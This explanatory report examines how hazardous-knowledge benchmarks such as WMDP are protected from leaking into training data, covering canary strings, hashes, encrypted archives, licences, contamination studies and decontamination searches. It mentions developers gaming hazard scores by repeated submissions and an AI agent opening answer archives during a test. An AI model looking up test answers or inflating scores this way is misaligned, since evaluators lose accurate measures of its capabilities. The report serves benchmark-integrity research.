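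The case for acting on data rests on experiments with biological models. The protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 did worse on viral tasks because their developers had left out viral data. When some of the proposal's authors trained Evo 2 on the missing human viruses, it improved. Maiwald and colleagues reversed a similar exclusion cheaply. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that leaving data out therefore offers little protection if anyone can download the data and add them back. Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

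Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data and lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would have guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. The proposal includes these safeguards because scientists who apply for human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health can wait months for decisions that are hard to challenge.

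Critics think restrictions could still do too much harm. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports warnings that they would slow science and international cooperation, and notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Some experts also doubt that excluding pathogen data would hold AI models back much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this. They base their levels on the assumption that data on laboratory-measured traits are especially important, but some models predict how well a virus will spread or reproduce from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revising.

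### From pathogen data to test questions

The case for restricting pathogen data depends on how hard the data are to produce. New measurements of how a virus behaves require a laboratory, trained staff and often years of work, so an attacker who can't download them may have no substitute. WMDP's questions cost about $50 each, and many came from papers that anyone can read. A language model can now draft similar ones in minutes, as Diamant and colleagues showed with harmless questions on nearby topics. Withholding a question set therefore hinders an attacker much less than withholding pathogen data.

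Models also learn different things from the two kinds of material. Large collections of biological measurements contain patterns that a model can learn but no person could find by reading. A set of multiple-choice questions contains a few thousand facts that a person can simply read. Questions with long expert solutions fall somewhere in between, so they are more comparable to pathogen data.

A test becomes less useful once models have trained on it, which can justify some restrictions on publishing even a harmless question set. This reason does not apply to data such as a virologist's measurements, which stay just as accurate however many people see them.

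Trusted research environments suit tests well. A developer could send an open-weight model to the organisation that holds the questions, which would run the test and return only the score, without the questions ever leaving. Closed models are harder to test this way because their developers are unlikely to hand over the parameters. The organisation would have to send its questions to the developer's servers under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them.

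Scores can also leak information. A developer who can submit a hundred versions of a model can keep whichever gets the lowest hazard score, even without seeing a question. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting how much data a user can download in a given period, and limiting the number of submissions would serve the same purpose here.

Another suggestion is to plant false records in a dataset to reveal misuse. A test could include questions about invented things, such as the filling of a pastry that does not exist, with the "right" answer chosen at random. On 20 such questions with four options each, a model that had not trained on them would get about five right by guessing. Its chance of getting 15 or more would be about four in a million, so a score that high would be strong evidence that the questions had leaked into its training data. A low score would not rule out a leak, because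 a model can train on questions without memorising them.

These measures cost money, and a slow or expensive system would shut out many of the people who find faults in tests. Bloomfield and colleagues propose publicly funding a shared research environment so that small laboratories could afford to comply. A benchmark's makers could reduce the problem by publishing most of their ordinary proxy questions and holding back a random sample. If WMDP's makers had held back a fifth of the current biology questions, they would have had about 255 for detecting contamination, with a margin of error of six points for a score near 60%. Outsiders could still have examined the other thousand or so. The sensitive questions would also need to stay private, but in a separate group, so that the random sample remained comparable with the public questions.

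## Do no-training requests and licences keep the questions out of training?

Publishers of a public question set can ask developers not to train on it, package the files so that automatic crawlers miss them, or choose a licence that restricts their use. These measures help careful developers avoid training on the questions by accident, but do little to stop a developer who wants to train on them. WMDP has only weak protection of this kind. It provides the questions in password-protected archives, but the password is printed beside the link, and its licence allows almost any use.

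### How a canary string works

A canary string is a unique code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. The bakers' guild, for example, could add the code "honeycake-canary-91c7e04b5d2a" to every page of its test. Anyone assembling a training corpus could then search for the code and drop each document containing it, without knowing anything about cakes or having a copy of the questions.

The code can also show that a developer did not drop the files. A model trained on them may have memorised the code, and the guild can prompt the model for it. The last twelve characters are random, so the chance of guessing them is about one in 280 trillion. A model that produces them has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, unless it looked the code up online or the code was in its prompt.

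*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of the quality of AI benchmarks, lists a canary string as good practice for both reasons. It recommends putting the string in the main evaluation code and in every public file of prompts or data.

Models sometimes reproduce a code imperfectly, so a maintainer needs a rule for near misses. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the model's output and computes

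similarity = 1 − lev(*w*, *t*) / max(|*w*|, |*t*|)

Here *w* is the text in the window, *t* is the canary string, the bars mean length in characters, and lev counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The string has 28 characters, so a version with two wrong characters scores 1 − 2/28, or 0.93. The benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens make up 22 of the characters. A model trained on text that only mentions the benchmark could produce those 22 and score at least 0.79, so the threshold has to be higher.

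AgentFairBench uses the same string in its public repository and on every question in its private set. The reasoning is that if a model recites the string and its developers never had access to the repository, the private set has leaked. A leak is hard to establish this way, because the developers could have picked up the string from a copy of the repository or an article about it. A separate string for the private set would give clearer evidence of a leak.

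### From BIG-bench to MedPhysBench

Canary strings for language-model benchmarks began with BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022. BIG-bench's makers put the string in each task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). They also meant people to include it when discussing the benchmark, according to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Many later benchmarks used a longer string that contained the BIG-bench one, so that a developer who searched only for the original would exclude their files too.

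GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, also has a canary string, and its makers ask users not to post the questions online. The request covers copies that the string can't protect, since a person who copies a question into a blog post will seldom copy the string with it.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, combines a canary string with a secret test. Ten computer programs generate the questions from numbers called seeds, and each program always produces the same question from the same seed. Nusrat published the seeds for 600 practice questions and used a secret key to derive the seeds for 1,200 test questions. Every question has a canary string that ends in the words "do not train".

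Nusrat also published a hash of the secret test. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The common version, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make a second file with the same code.

If Nusrat later reveals the test questions, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. A match would prove that Nusrat had not swapped any questions since publishing the hash. Strictly, this hash fixes the numbers that go into the questions, and hashes of the software fix the wording and grading. A hash rules out changes made in response to the scores only if the maintainer publishes it before running the tests.

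A matching hash does not show that the questions stayed secret, that no model trained on them or that the answers are right. After the test runs, Nusrat found that some questions about radiation shielding differed from the official report they were based on. The hash had been computed from the version that contained those mistakes.

The secret key is what keeps the test questions out of training corpora, but it leaves a gap because Nusrat has to send the questions to each model's provider to run the test. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that addresses this gap by hiding outsiders' test questions from the developer.

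### Which devices hazard sets use

BIG-bench, GPQA and MedPhysBench test general or professional knowledge. Li and colleagues' introductory page (readme) for the WMDP repository contains no canary string and doesn't ask developers to keep the questions out of training. *SciHazard* (2026) released its whole dataset of 2,400 harmful and 600 harmless science questions, along with its prompt templates and question-writing process, so that others could reproduce and audit the work. The Virology Capabilities Test relies instead on keeping its questions private.

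If WMDP's makers published a hash of the file containing their 122 withheld hazard questions, an auditor who later received the file could confirm that it had not changed, and nobody else would learn anything from the hash. They should add some random text to the file and hash it as a whole, because if each question had its own hash, someone could guess the wording of a short question, hash the guess and find out whether it was in the test.

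### Do developers leave the files out?

Many developers have not excluded every document containing the BIG-bench canary string from their training data. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog note on another person's experiments, reports that GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can reproduce the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a tester also got it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The post describes the Anthropic cases as puzzling because the company's public statements often strongly imply that it uses canary strings to filter its training data.

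An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes from the recital that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That goes further than the evidence because, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, points out, the code can also appear in ordinary posts. A developer could remove every benchmark question, keep a few such posts and still end up with a model that recites the code.

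The code is also easier to memorise than the questions, because it is the same in every task and in discussions of the benchmark, while any one question may appear only a few times. The GPT-4 experiments fit this explanation, since the model could recite the code but perfectly reproduced large portions of only four of the 19 tasks tested. If a model recites a canary string, that is therefore good evidence that its developer did not filter on the string, but weak evidence about how many questions the model has memorised.

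Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter on canary strings and uses other methods to find benchmark text and keep it out of training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that these methods are weaker because they miss benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to look for. They could also miss pages that discuss an answer or contain a model's written reasoning about a question, even if the author had included a canary string to keep the page out.

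A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's approach is stronger. It aims to remove any text that includes a benchmark question, with or without the code, so it should catch most of those pages. Each method finds documents that the other misses. The commenter would use both, and searching for a fixed string takes very little compute.

The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which looked for benchmark questions in the output of four base models. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later training that makes a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which was in the prompt. The table shows the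 share of questions that leaked on four of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (main set) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench) | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

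ERNIE could write out about 155 of GPQA's 448 questions, so neither the canary string nor the request to users kept them out of that model's training. The experiment does not show how they got in. Baidu may have included the original files or collected copies without the canary string. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* acknowledges that the zeros for the other models do not prove that the training data were clean. The BBH figures could be partly coincidence, because some of its tasks use short, formulaic questions that a model could reproduce by chance.

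The benchmarks differ in age, size and popularity, so the table cannot show how much difference a canary string makes. None of the 20 tests hazardous knowledge, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment on WMDP. This requires a base model that anyone can run, but no access to the training data.

The paper also looked for signs of leakage from later training, which models have had less time to forget. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This evidence is weaker than a word-for-word match because another model judged the answers, and a capable model might have inferred some of the rules.

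Developers seldom report enough for outsiders to tell whether they searched for benchmark text and what they found. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five kinds of contamination and proposes that developers state their precautions alongside each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents from AI organisations and researchers and found none that addressed all five kinds. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, so the paper's more detailed percentages are less reliable than that overall result.

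### How questions lose the code

A canary string works only while it stays with the questions, and ordinary data processing can separate them. Suppose the guild stores its test as a spreadsheet with columns for the question, the options, the answer and the code. A company that converts the spreadsheet into training examples will keep the first three columns and probably discard the fourth because it looks unnecessary. If it does, anyone who searches the company's dataset for the code will find nothing, even though the dataset contains every question.

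A canary string that appears only at the top of a file is lost when somebody splits the file into separate questions, so Nusrat's practice of attaching it to every question is safer. But some developers remove lines that recur across many documents, because such lines are usually menus or legal notices. A canary string recurs by design, so this step could delete it and leave the questions. Developers should therefore search for canary strings before removing repeated text.

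Rewording defeats both the code and most searches for the questions themselves, because those searches look for runs of words shared by the corpus and the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues treat a paraphrased, translated or reformatted question as the same kind of contamination as an exact copy, because all of them come from the released test. They cite an experiment in which filters missed rephrased test questions, and training a 13-billion-parameter model on those questions raised its score to GPT-4's level.

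A developer who has never seen WMDP may also train on the open-access papers behind many of its biology questions, and a code in the question files does not prevent this. Angulo and colleagues class this as a separate kind of contamination, which even keeping a test private does not prevent.

These measures depend on the developer wanting to avoid the questions. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that a canary string works only if developers know about it and act on it, and that it is useless against one who deliberately trains on a test to raise a score. Such a developer could use the string to find more copies. This matters little for a mathematics test, but the makers of a hazard set that has not spread widely should consider whether they want every copy to be easy to find.

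### What WMDP's archives block

The WMDP readme links to three copies of the questions. Two are password-protected archives on Amazon's and Google's file-storage services, and the readme gives the password beside each link. The third is an ordinary download from a site that hosts datasets.

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends encrypting test data and publishing the key with it. People can still read the questions, but an automatic crawler collects only scrambled data unless somebody has programmed it to find the key and decrypt the file. Compressing the file without encrypting it would be less reliable because, according to *BetterBench*, some crawling systems unpack such files automatically.

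The protection works only if no other readable copies exist. WMDP's third link bypasses the archives, and with Inspect Evals people can easily run the questions without opening an archive by hand. Other copies can appear wherever researchers publish test prompts, sample questions or a model's answers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* advises people to treat prompts that contain test questions as test data, and to keep them out of papers and online demonstrations. It also asks dataset sites not to display test questions in their online viewers, which turn a file into a readable web page.

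The archives do not stop a person who wants the questions. A dataset company's employee can open one in seconds and copy its contents into a product. An AI agent taking the test with web access can open one too, if it finds the readme. Angulo and colleagues also count answers that a model looks up during a test as contamination, and removing the questions from its training data does not prevent such lookups.

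The password-protected archives therefore protect mainly against a few stray copies in a web crawl. Copies in fine-tuning collections are a more serious worry, but the password does little to prevent them because people usually assemble those collections deliberately.

### What the MIT licence permits

The WMDP repository is under the MIT licence, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the material "without restriction", on the sole condition that copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence.

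A company can therefore include material under this licence in a commercial dataset without paying or asking, and it can let its customers train on that dataset. The licence has no clause on training, but permission to use the material without restriction is broad enough to cover it. The licence may not cover the WMDP questions, however, because it was written for software and its documentation, and people download the questions through separate links. A company should check which terms come with the copy it downloads.

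The licence has no terms about hazard because it deals with copyright, setting out what copying the authors allow. Programmers use the same MIT text for a calendar app and for a tool that breaks into computers. "MIT" in a dataset catalogue shows that copying is permitted, not that anyone checked whether the contents are safe. For WMDP, the evidence about safety comes from the expert screening that its makers carried out separately.

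Copyright is also limited because it protects the wording of a question but not the fact in it. Someone who reads that a baker chills dough to make it firmer can write a new question about that fact without the copyright holder's permission. Even a strict licence on WMDP would not stop a company from writing its own questions on the same published findings.

### Does a request in a readme bind anyone?

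A no-training request on its own usually creates no legal duty. A contract generally binds only people who agree to it, and someone who downloads the file from another site may never have seen the readme. A maintainer can make the ban on training a condition of the licence, so that people who break it lose their permission to copy. But a sentence such as "please do not train on this data" reads as a request rather than a condition, especially beside a licence that allows unrestricted use.

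Suppose the guild publishes its test under the MIT licence and asks in the readme that nobody train on it. A company that trains on the test ignores that request, but the guild has already given it permission through the licence. If the guild instead makes each user accept a no-training rule before downloading, and a company breaks that rule, the guild can accuse it of breach of contract. The rule doesn't cover people who get the file from somebody else, because they never agreed to it.

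Whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted text is also disputed, and the answer differs between countries. Where permission is not needed, a licence that forbids training may have little force under copyright, and the maintainer would have to rely on a contract. Requests and licence terms are therefore least effective against developers who care little about the maintainer's wishes.

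MedPhysBench shows why a no-training request needs careful wording. Nusrat says that documents containing the canary string should stay out of training corpora. But the code is available under the MIT licence, and Nusrat lists reinforcement learning on the practice questions as one of the benchmark's uses. These positions are compatible if the request applies to collecting text for a corpus and the permitted use is rewarding a model for solving generated problems. A developer who read only "do not train" in the canary string would miss that distinction. Nusrat also accepts that reinforcement learning on the practice questions would make the secret test less informative about the model, and that generating a new test with a new key would only partly solve this.

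A request with no legal force can still work, because most developers want to know how capable their models are and curators can see from a clear request what to leave out. It also removes the excuse that nobody knew the maintainers objected. WMDP's makers could easily add one, though it would reach only people who read the current page. It would need to exempt the research they want to encourage, such as training probes to check unlearned models.

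### Licences that restrict use

Some licences restrict how data can be used. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* suggests releasing encrypted test data under a "No Derivatives" licence, which lets people share a work but not a changed version of it. The licence would give a maintainer grounds to object if a company translated the questions or sold them with newly written solutions.

A No Derivatives licence would help less against plain copies. The current version from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard licences, does not count moving a work into another format as changing it, and allows it. A company could argue that decrypting the questions and posting them is only a change of format. The licence also lets people make changed versions that they do not share, so it does not clearly forbid private training. A maintainer who wants to rule out decrypted copies or private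 training needs to say so explicitly.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) allow people to use and share a model or dataset but list forbidden uses, and anyone who passes it on has to apply the same restrictions. The makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion released them under such licences in 2022.

A typical list forbids harmful applications such as spreading disinformation or exploiting children. Training an ordinary chatbot on hazard questions is not one of these, so a standard RAIL would probably not forbid it. A hazard set would need its own clause, which might forbid training any model for release on the questions but allow training for safety research inside an organisation. The drafter would then have to decide whether a filter for dangerous requests counts as safety research if a company sells it.

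In 2023, Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute formerly called the Allen Institute for AI, introduced its ImpACT licences. They came in low-, medium- and high-risk versions, with restrictions meant to match the risk of each model or dataset. Ai2 used the medium-risk version for Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus it had built to train its own language models. Users had to give contact details, state what they planned to do and disclose anything they made from Dolma. They also had to pass on the same restrictions and avoid prohibited uses such as military surveillance.

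In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma, its best-known corpus, to ODC-BY, a standard data licence that allows commercial use as long as users give credit. Ai2 had designed a system of risk tiers, but with this change it dropped that system for Dolma, including the rules on disclosure and prohibited uses. This does not show that risk tiers are wrong for hazard sets, because general web text is a different case from a few thousand questions about weapons.

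There are several objections to use restrictions. They conflict with the usual definition of open-source software, which does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of work. They are also hard to combine. A company that merges fifty datasets has to satisfy the terms of all of them, and a clause against training in any one would make that dataset unusable for the company's purpose. Terms such as "harmful" are also vague, so cautious lawyers may keep legitimate researchers away from material that the maintainer wanted them to study.

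Enforcement is a more serious problem. The maintainer has to discover that a company used the questions, prove it and pay for a legal case, and a private training run leaves little evidence. A licence will not deter an attacker who is prepared to break weapons laws. These objections are strong if the aim is to prevent deliberate misuse, but they matter less if it is to keep the questions out of commercial datasets, because the companies that sell those can be identified and have customers and lawyers. A clear no-training clause would give such a company a practical reason to leave the questions out, even if nobody went to court.

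WMDP's makers could add a no-training clause to a new version, but people who already have copies under the MIT licence could reasonably keep relying on that licence. Ai2 avoided this difficulty when it loosened Dolma's terms, because the change gave users more rights. A maintainer who wants a no-training rule to cover every copy has to include it in the first release.

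## How do dataset curators decide where the questions go?

Requests and licences leave most of the decision to the curator, the person or team who chooses and documents a dataset's sources. A curator may download a set of hazardous-knowledge questions deliberately, or find it in somebody else's collection under a heading such as "science questions". The curator can then train on it, keep it for evaluation only, put it in a portion restricted to researchers, or leave it out.

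### What each choice involves

Training on the questions makes sense when the purpose requires it, as when a researcher trains a probe to check an unlearned model. A curator who builds a dataset for other people decides for them whether to train on the questions, and they may not notice.

Keeping the questions for evaluation preserves the test. Besides labeling them, the curator has to store them in a separate file that training software does not load by default and search the training portion for other copies. Inspect Evals keeps WMDP in a collection that contains only tests, next to the code that scores a model's answers, so someone who installs the collection is unlikely to mistake the questions for training examples.

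Curators can put the questions in a restricted portion of the dataset that users must apply to access. The WMDP questions are already public, so this doesn't keep them secret, but it does prevent users from getting them by default with the rest of the data. Restricted access is better suited to question sets that include detailed expert solutions. Someone has to review the applications, which a small dataset project may not have the resources to do.

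Leaving the questions out is the simplest choice for the finished product. The curator still needs a private copy to check whether other sources contain the same questions.

### Licence, test and hazard

A curator needs to know whether the copyright holder's licence allows the planned use, whether people use the source as a test, and whether a model or reader could learn something from it that would help someone cause serious harm. Whether the source is a test affects what later scores will mean. Passing one of these checks is no evidence of passing another, but a curator who only asks "can we use this?" may check only the licence.

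OpenGPT-X is a project based in Germany to build open language models for European languages. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) gives the checklist the project used to select ready-made datasets. The checklist covers the licence, data protection, language, subject, errors in the text, age, whether people wrote the text, and overlap with datasets already chosen. It has no item on whether a dataset is a benchmark or whether its subject is dangerous.

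The team applied even the licence check loosely. Its checklist excludes any dataset that fails an item, and one item requires a permissive licence. Of the 75 datasets the team processed, 52% had permissive licences and 44% had restrictive ones, so it evidently made many exceptions. Many of the datasets' official websites did not mention a licence, and the team could not determine the right one for some datasets.

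OpenGPT-X filtered harmful content only from web-crawl text. It used a small language model trained on adult material and rejected any page that the model could predict very well, since such a page probably resembled that material, so a virology question would pass. The project did not apply this filter to ready-made datasets, because Brandizzi and colleagues assumed that their makers had already checked the quality. From those datasets, it removed only documents whose language was unclear or that were shorter than 200 characters. If each question were its own document, the length rule would delete the earlier question about chilled dough, which has fewer than 150 characters including its options, but keep a longer question on any subject.

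### A licence list for every source

PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B is a two-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University and Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. Its makers released the parameters, training data and code. The *PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists every training source with its licence. The team left out NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets because their terms forbid redistribution and even public display.

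The list includes an entry called "downstream", which combines six benchmark datasets totaling 12.6 million tokens: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC and OpenBookQA (school science), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (everyday reasoning). The model trained on them ten times in the fourth of its five training phases and thirty times in the last. Luo and colleagues also report the finished model's scores on all of these benchmarks except OpenBookQA.

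Most benchmarks of this kind come with separate sets of training and test questions, called splits. Training on the training split is ordinary practice, but training on the test split invalidates the score. The Kaiyuan report does not name the splits used or describe any search for test questions in the training data. It mentions deduplication, but that removes repeated text within the training data, so one copy of any test question would remain.

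Judging by the scores, the team seems to have used training splits. Kaiyuan got 58.1% on HellaSwag, while OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model, got 61.6%. In the contamination experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model of similar size scored 68% on questions it had seen only four times. Forty passes over the HellaSwag test questions near the end of training should have produced a much higher score than 58%. On WinoGrande, Kaiyuan came first among the 14 models compared, but only by a fraction of a point, which training on the training split could explain. The list should have included a column stating which split was used, so that readers would not have to infer it from the results.

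The licence column also has gaps, with "Not Specified" entered for OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and a collection of mathematics examples. Luo and colleagues nevertheless released their data under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and hope that others can reuse all of it without legal risk. The list doesn't support that hope for these three sources, because a missing licence doesn't give permission for reuse.

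FriendliAI's *Why Puro-2B?*, a page about another small open model, describes a more cautious licence label. Puro-2B's developers put their own code and parameters under Apache 2.0 where marked, but labelled the combined dataset's licence "other" because its parts keep their original terms. A table on the dataset's page lists those terms. This label is more accurate, though less convenient for a customer who wants a one-word answer.

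### A licence check that stops the build

A busy team can forget to consult a list of its decisions. Teke made the list part of the software when building a small Turkish model that answers questions with a fixed set of options. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) describes a licence manifest, a file with an entry for every data file. The program that assembles the training data stops with an error if an entry is missing or has a licence that is not allowed. The allowed licences are Apache 2.0, MIT, CC0 and two versions of CC BY, and text written for the project is also allowed.

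Teke points out that the manifest shows which licence the collector attached, but this may not be enough to establish that every text in the collection is free to use. For some sources, the licence covers the collection as a whole, while the rights to each text stay with its author or the website that published it.

The next table applies a rule like Teke's to several sources already discussed. Licences are taken from the Kaiyuan list, except for WMDP. For WMDP, the table uses the repository's licence, which may not cover the questions.

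| Source | Licence | Passes the licence rule | Is it a test? | Hazardous subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Not specified | No | Yes | No |
| ARC | CC BY-SA 4.0 | No | Yes | No |
| MMLU | MIT | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| WMDP questions | MIT | Yes | Yes | Yes, screened proxies |
| WMDP biology forget corpus | Access agreement | No | No | Yes |

Applied correctly, the rule would exclude two sets of school science questions and admit WMDP, because it covers only copyright terms. MMLU and WMDP would also look alike to a curator in a hurry, because both have four-option questions and an MIT label. In addition, the copy of MMLU in the Kaiyuan list comes from the account of the Center for AI Safety, which helped to make WMDP.

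Teke did not rely on the licence rule to keep tests out of training, and ran a separate search for benchmark text.

### Declaring what was used for each benchmark

Sources and benchmarks do not match up one to one, so a list of sources can't tell a reader how far training prepared a model for a particular test. StartLux-Decision, a family of models that choose between given options, has a table arranged the other way round. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), Zhuang, Su and colleagues take 38 benchmarks and state what related data they used in the second of three training stages. These are some of the entries:

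| Related training data | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own training split | GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande |
| New questions, generated or model-written | BBH, MuSR, ChessBench |
| Related data, "layout only" | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro |
| None | HLE, ToolRet, CRUXEval |

"Layout only" presumably means that the training data had other questions in the same format. The distinction is useful because practice with a format can raise a score slightly without adding knowledge, as *Deep Ignorance* found with multiple-choice questions. The table shows that the GSM8K score comes from a model that practised on GSM8K's training questions, while the HLE score reflects no such practice in that stage.

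Zhuang and colleagues also state that they trained on no evaluation item. However, their table covers preview versions of the models and omits the first training stage, in which the training and development splits of 15 benchmarks made up 10% to 26% of the examples. Some benchmarks keep their test answers secret, so researchers often report scores on the development questions instead. Doing that with one of these models could mean testing it on its own training data, even though Zhuang and colleagues kept to their rule.

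The team handled mixed licences by restricting use and redistribution. The code is under Apache 2.0, but the models' parameters are free only for non-commercial use, and the team does not redistribute the examples written by other companies' models. Luo and colleagues had instead excluded a source so that they could release everything. Both approaches deal with licence terms, and neither helps a curator decide what to do with a permissively licensed hazard set.

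A table like this could easily have a row for WMDP. If a developer wrote "none" or "questions used to train a safety classifier" there, readers would have most of what they need to interpret a hazard score. But outsiders could check the entry only by searching the training data.

### How a text search finds the questions, or misses them

Decontamination usually begins with a search for shared runs of words. Teke looked for shared 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive items, normally words. The question "Why does a baker chill the dough before rolling it?" has ten words, so it contains three 8-grams, the first of which is "why does a baker chill the dough before". The program flags any training example that contains at least one of the three.

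This works well for exact copies, even when someone has reordered the answer options. But suppose the question appears in a dataset as "Why do bakers chill the dough before rolling it out?" The longest shared run is now six words, "chill the dough before rolling it", so the search finds nothing.

Teke added a second search for near-duplicates, which compares texts as a whole. One common way is to split each text into short runs, here of three words, and compute

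similarity = runs found in both texts / runs found in either text

The two versions of the dough question have eight three-word runs each and share four. Together they have twelve different runs, so their similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. Comparing every training example with every test question this way would be slow, so Teke used a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns a random-looking number to each run and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so repeating this with many different numberings gives a good estimate from a short list of numbers.

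The next table compares the original question with four texts that a training dataset might contain.

| Text in the training data | Longest shared run | Caught by 8-word search | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does a baker chill the dough before rolling it? | 10 words | Yes | 1.00 |
| Why do bakers chill the dough before rolling it out? | 6 words | No | 0.33 |
| How does an hour in the fridge help someone roll out pastry? | 1 word | No | 0.00 |
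| Chill the dough before rolling it into balls. | 6 words | No | 0.40 |

The last text is an ordinary line from a recipe, but it is more similar to the original question than the lightly reworded version is. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the rewording would also delete the recipe, as would shortening the search to six words. In a large corpus, either change could remove a lot of harmless text. Neither search would catch the question about the fridge at any setting, though it tests the same fact, so a curator would need a language model or a person to compare meanings.

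Zhuang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by recording where each example came from. They put examples derived from the same original text in one "parent group" and remove the whole group if any of them matches a test question. If a curator had made both dough questions from the same cookbook page, a match with the first would remove the second as well. This works only when the record of origins is complete, and a reworded question that comes from somebody else's dataset usually has no such record.

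A search also finds only the benchmarks on its list. Teke's list had 70 evaluation sets containing 328,398 items, plus the benchmark that Teke planned to report. Zhuang and colleagues' list included the tests they use for their own models. Developers have a reason to protect the scores they publish, but a company that sells cookery chatbots and never measures weapons knowledge has no such reason to add WMDP to its list. If its training data contains WMDP questions, they will stay there, and a customer who later tests the chatbot on them will get an inflated score.

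A benchmark can contaminate training data even when none of its text appears there. Teke tested an early version of the Turkish model, read the results on the full test set, and wrote new training data to correct the model's mistakes. Such data can inflate the next score even if it shares no sentences with the test. Teke disclosed this and marked the affected results "shaped by reading the test results". A developer who studies which WMDP questions a model gets wrong and then commissions training material on those subjects would create the same problem, and the material itself might be hazardous.

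### Do curators give reasons for including or excluding WMDP?

No curator of a general training dataset appears to have published a reason for including or excluding WMDP. Most people who mention it are researchers and developers with a narrower purpose, such as testing a model or studying unlearning.

This silence is hard to interpret because curators usually describe the sources they used and seldom mention the ones they rejected. Kaiyuan's list contains no hazard set, but its makers may never have considered one. Unusually, they do explain why they left out the Nemotron data, but they cite only licence terms.

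Some lists of training data are also too general to show whether a benchmark was included. Zhuang and colleagues report that "knowledge and commonsense multiple-choice questions" made up 7.1% of the first-stage data for their smaller models, or about 190,000 examples. WMDP's 3,668 questions would fit under that heading and make up less than 2% of those examples. Nothing suggests that they were included, but a reader could not tell from the heading. Naming each dataset, as Luo and colleagues do, is much more informative than reporting percentages by category.

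A short list of deliberate exclusions, with the reason for each, would help because the reason affects how a curator treats the next dataset. A curator who left out WMDP because it is a test would also exclude a harmless mathematics test but might accept a virology textbook, while one who left it out because its subject is hazardous might accept the mathematics test and exclude the textbook.

### One question set, two products

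Suppose a university group publishes 2,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, with an answer key. Experts have screened the questions, and an MIT licence clearly covers them. Someone else has a language model write detailed solutions to 500 of them and releases the expanded set under the same licence. A company finds the expanded set while working on an internal safety classifier, which flags dangerous requests to its chatbot, and a commercial instruction dataset, which contains questions and good answers that customers use to fine-tune their own models.

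The licence allows both uses. The duty to keep the copyright notice matters only for the instruction dataset, because the classifier's training data never leaves the company.

The questions' role as a test matters much more for the instruction dataset than for the classifier. A customer who fine-tuned a model on that dataset could no longer rely on the model's hazard score on those questions. The customer, and anyone who later built on the model, might not know this. Training the classifier on the questions doesn't affect the chatbot's score, as long as the company keeps them out of the chatbot's training data. The company can still test the classifier if it holds 500 questions out of training, enough to measure a detection rate near 90% to within about three percentage points.

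The hazard also depends on the product. A classifier only returns a probability for each request, so it can't explain chemistry, and the company can delete the answers and solutions before training it. An instruction dataset teaches models to answer, so the main concern there is the 500 written solutions, which nobody has screened.

The questions have some value for the classifier because they show which subjects experts worry about. They would make up 0.2% of an instruction dataset of a million examples, so customers would hardly notice their absence.

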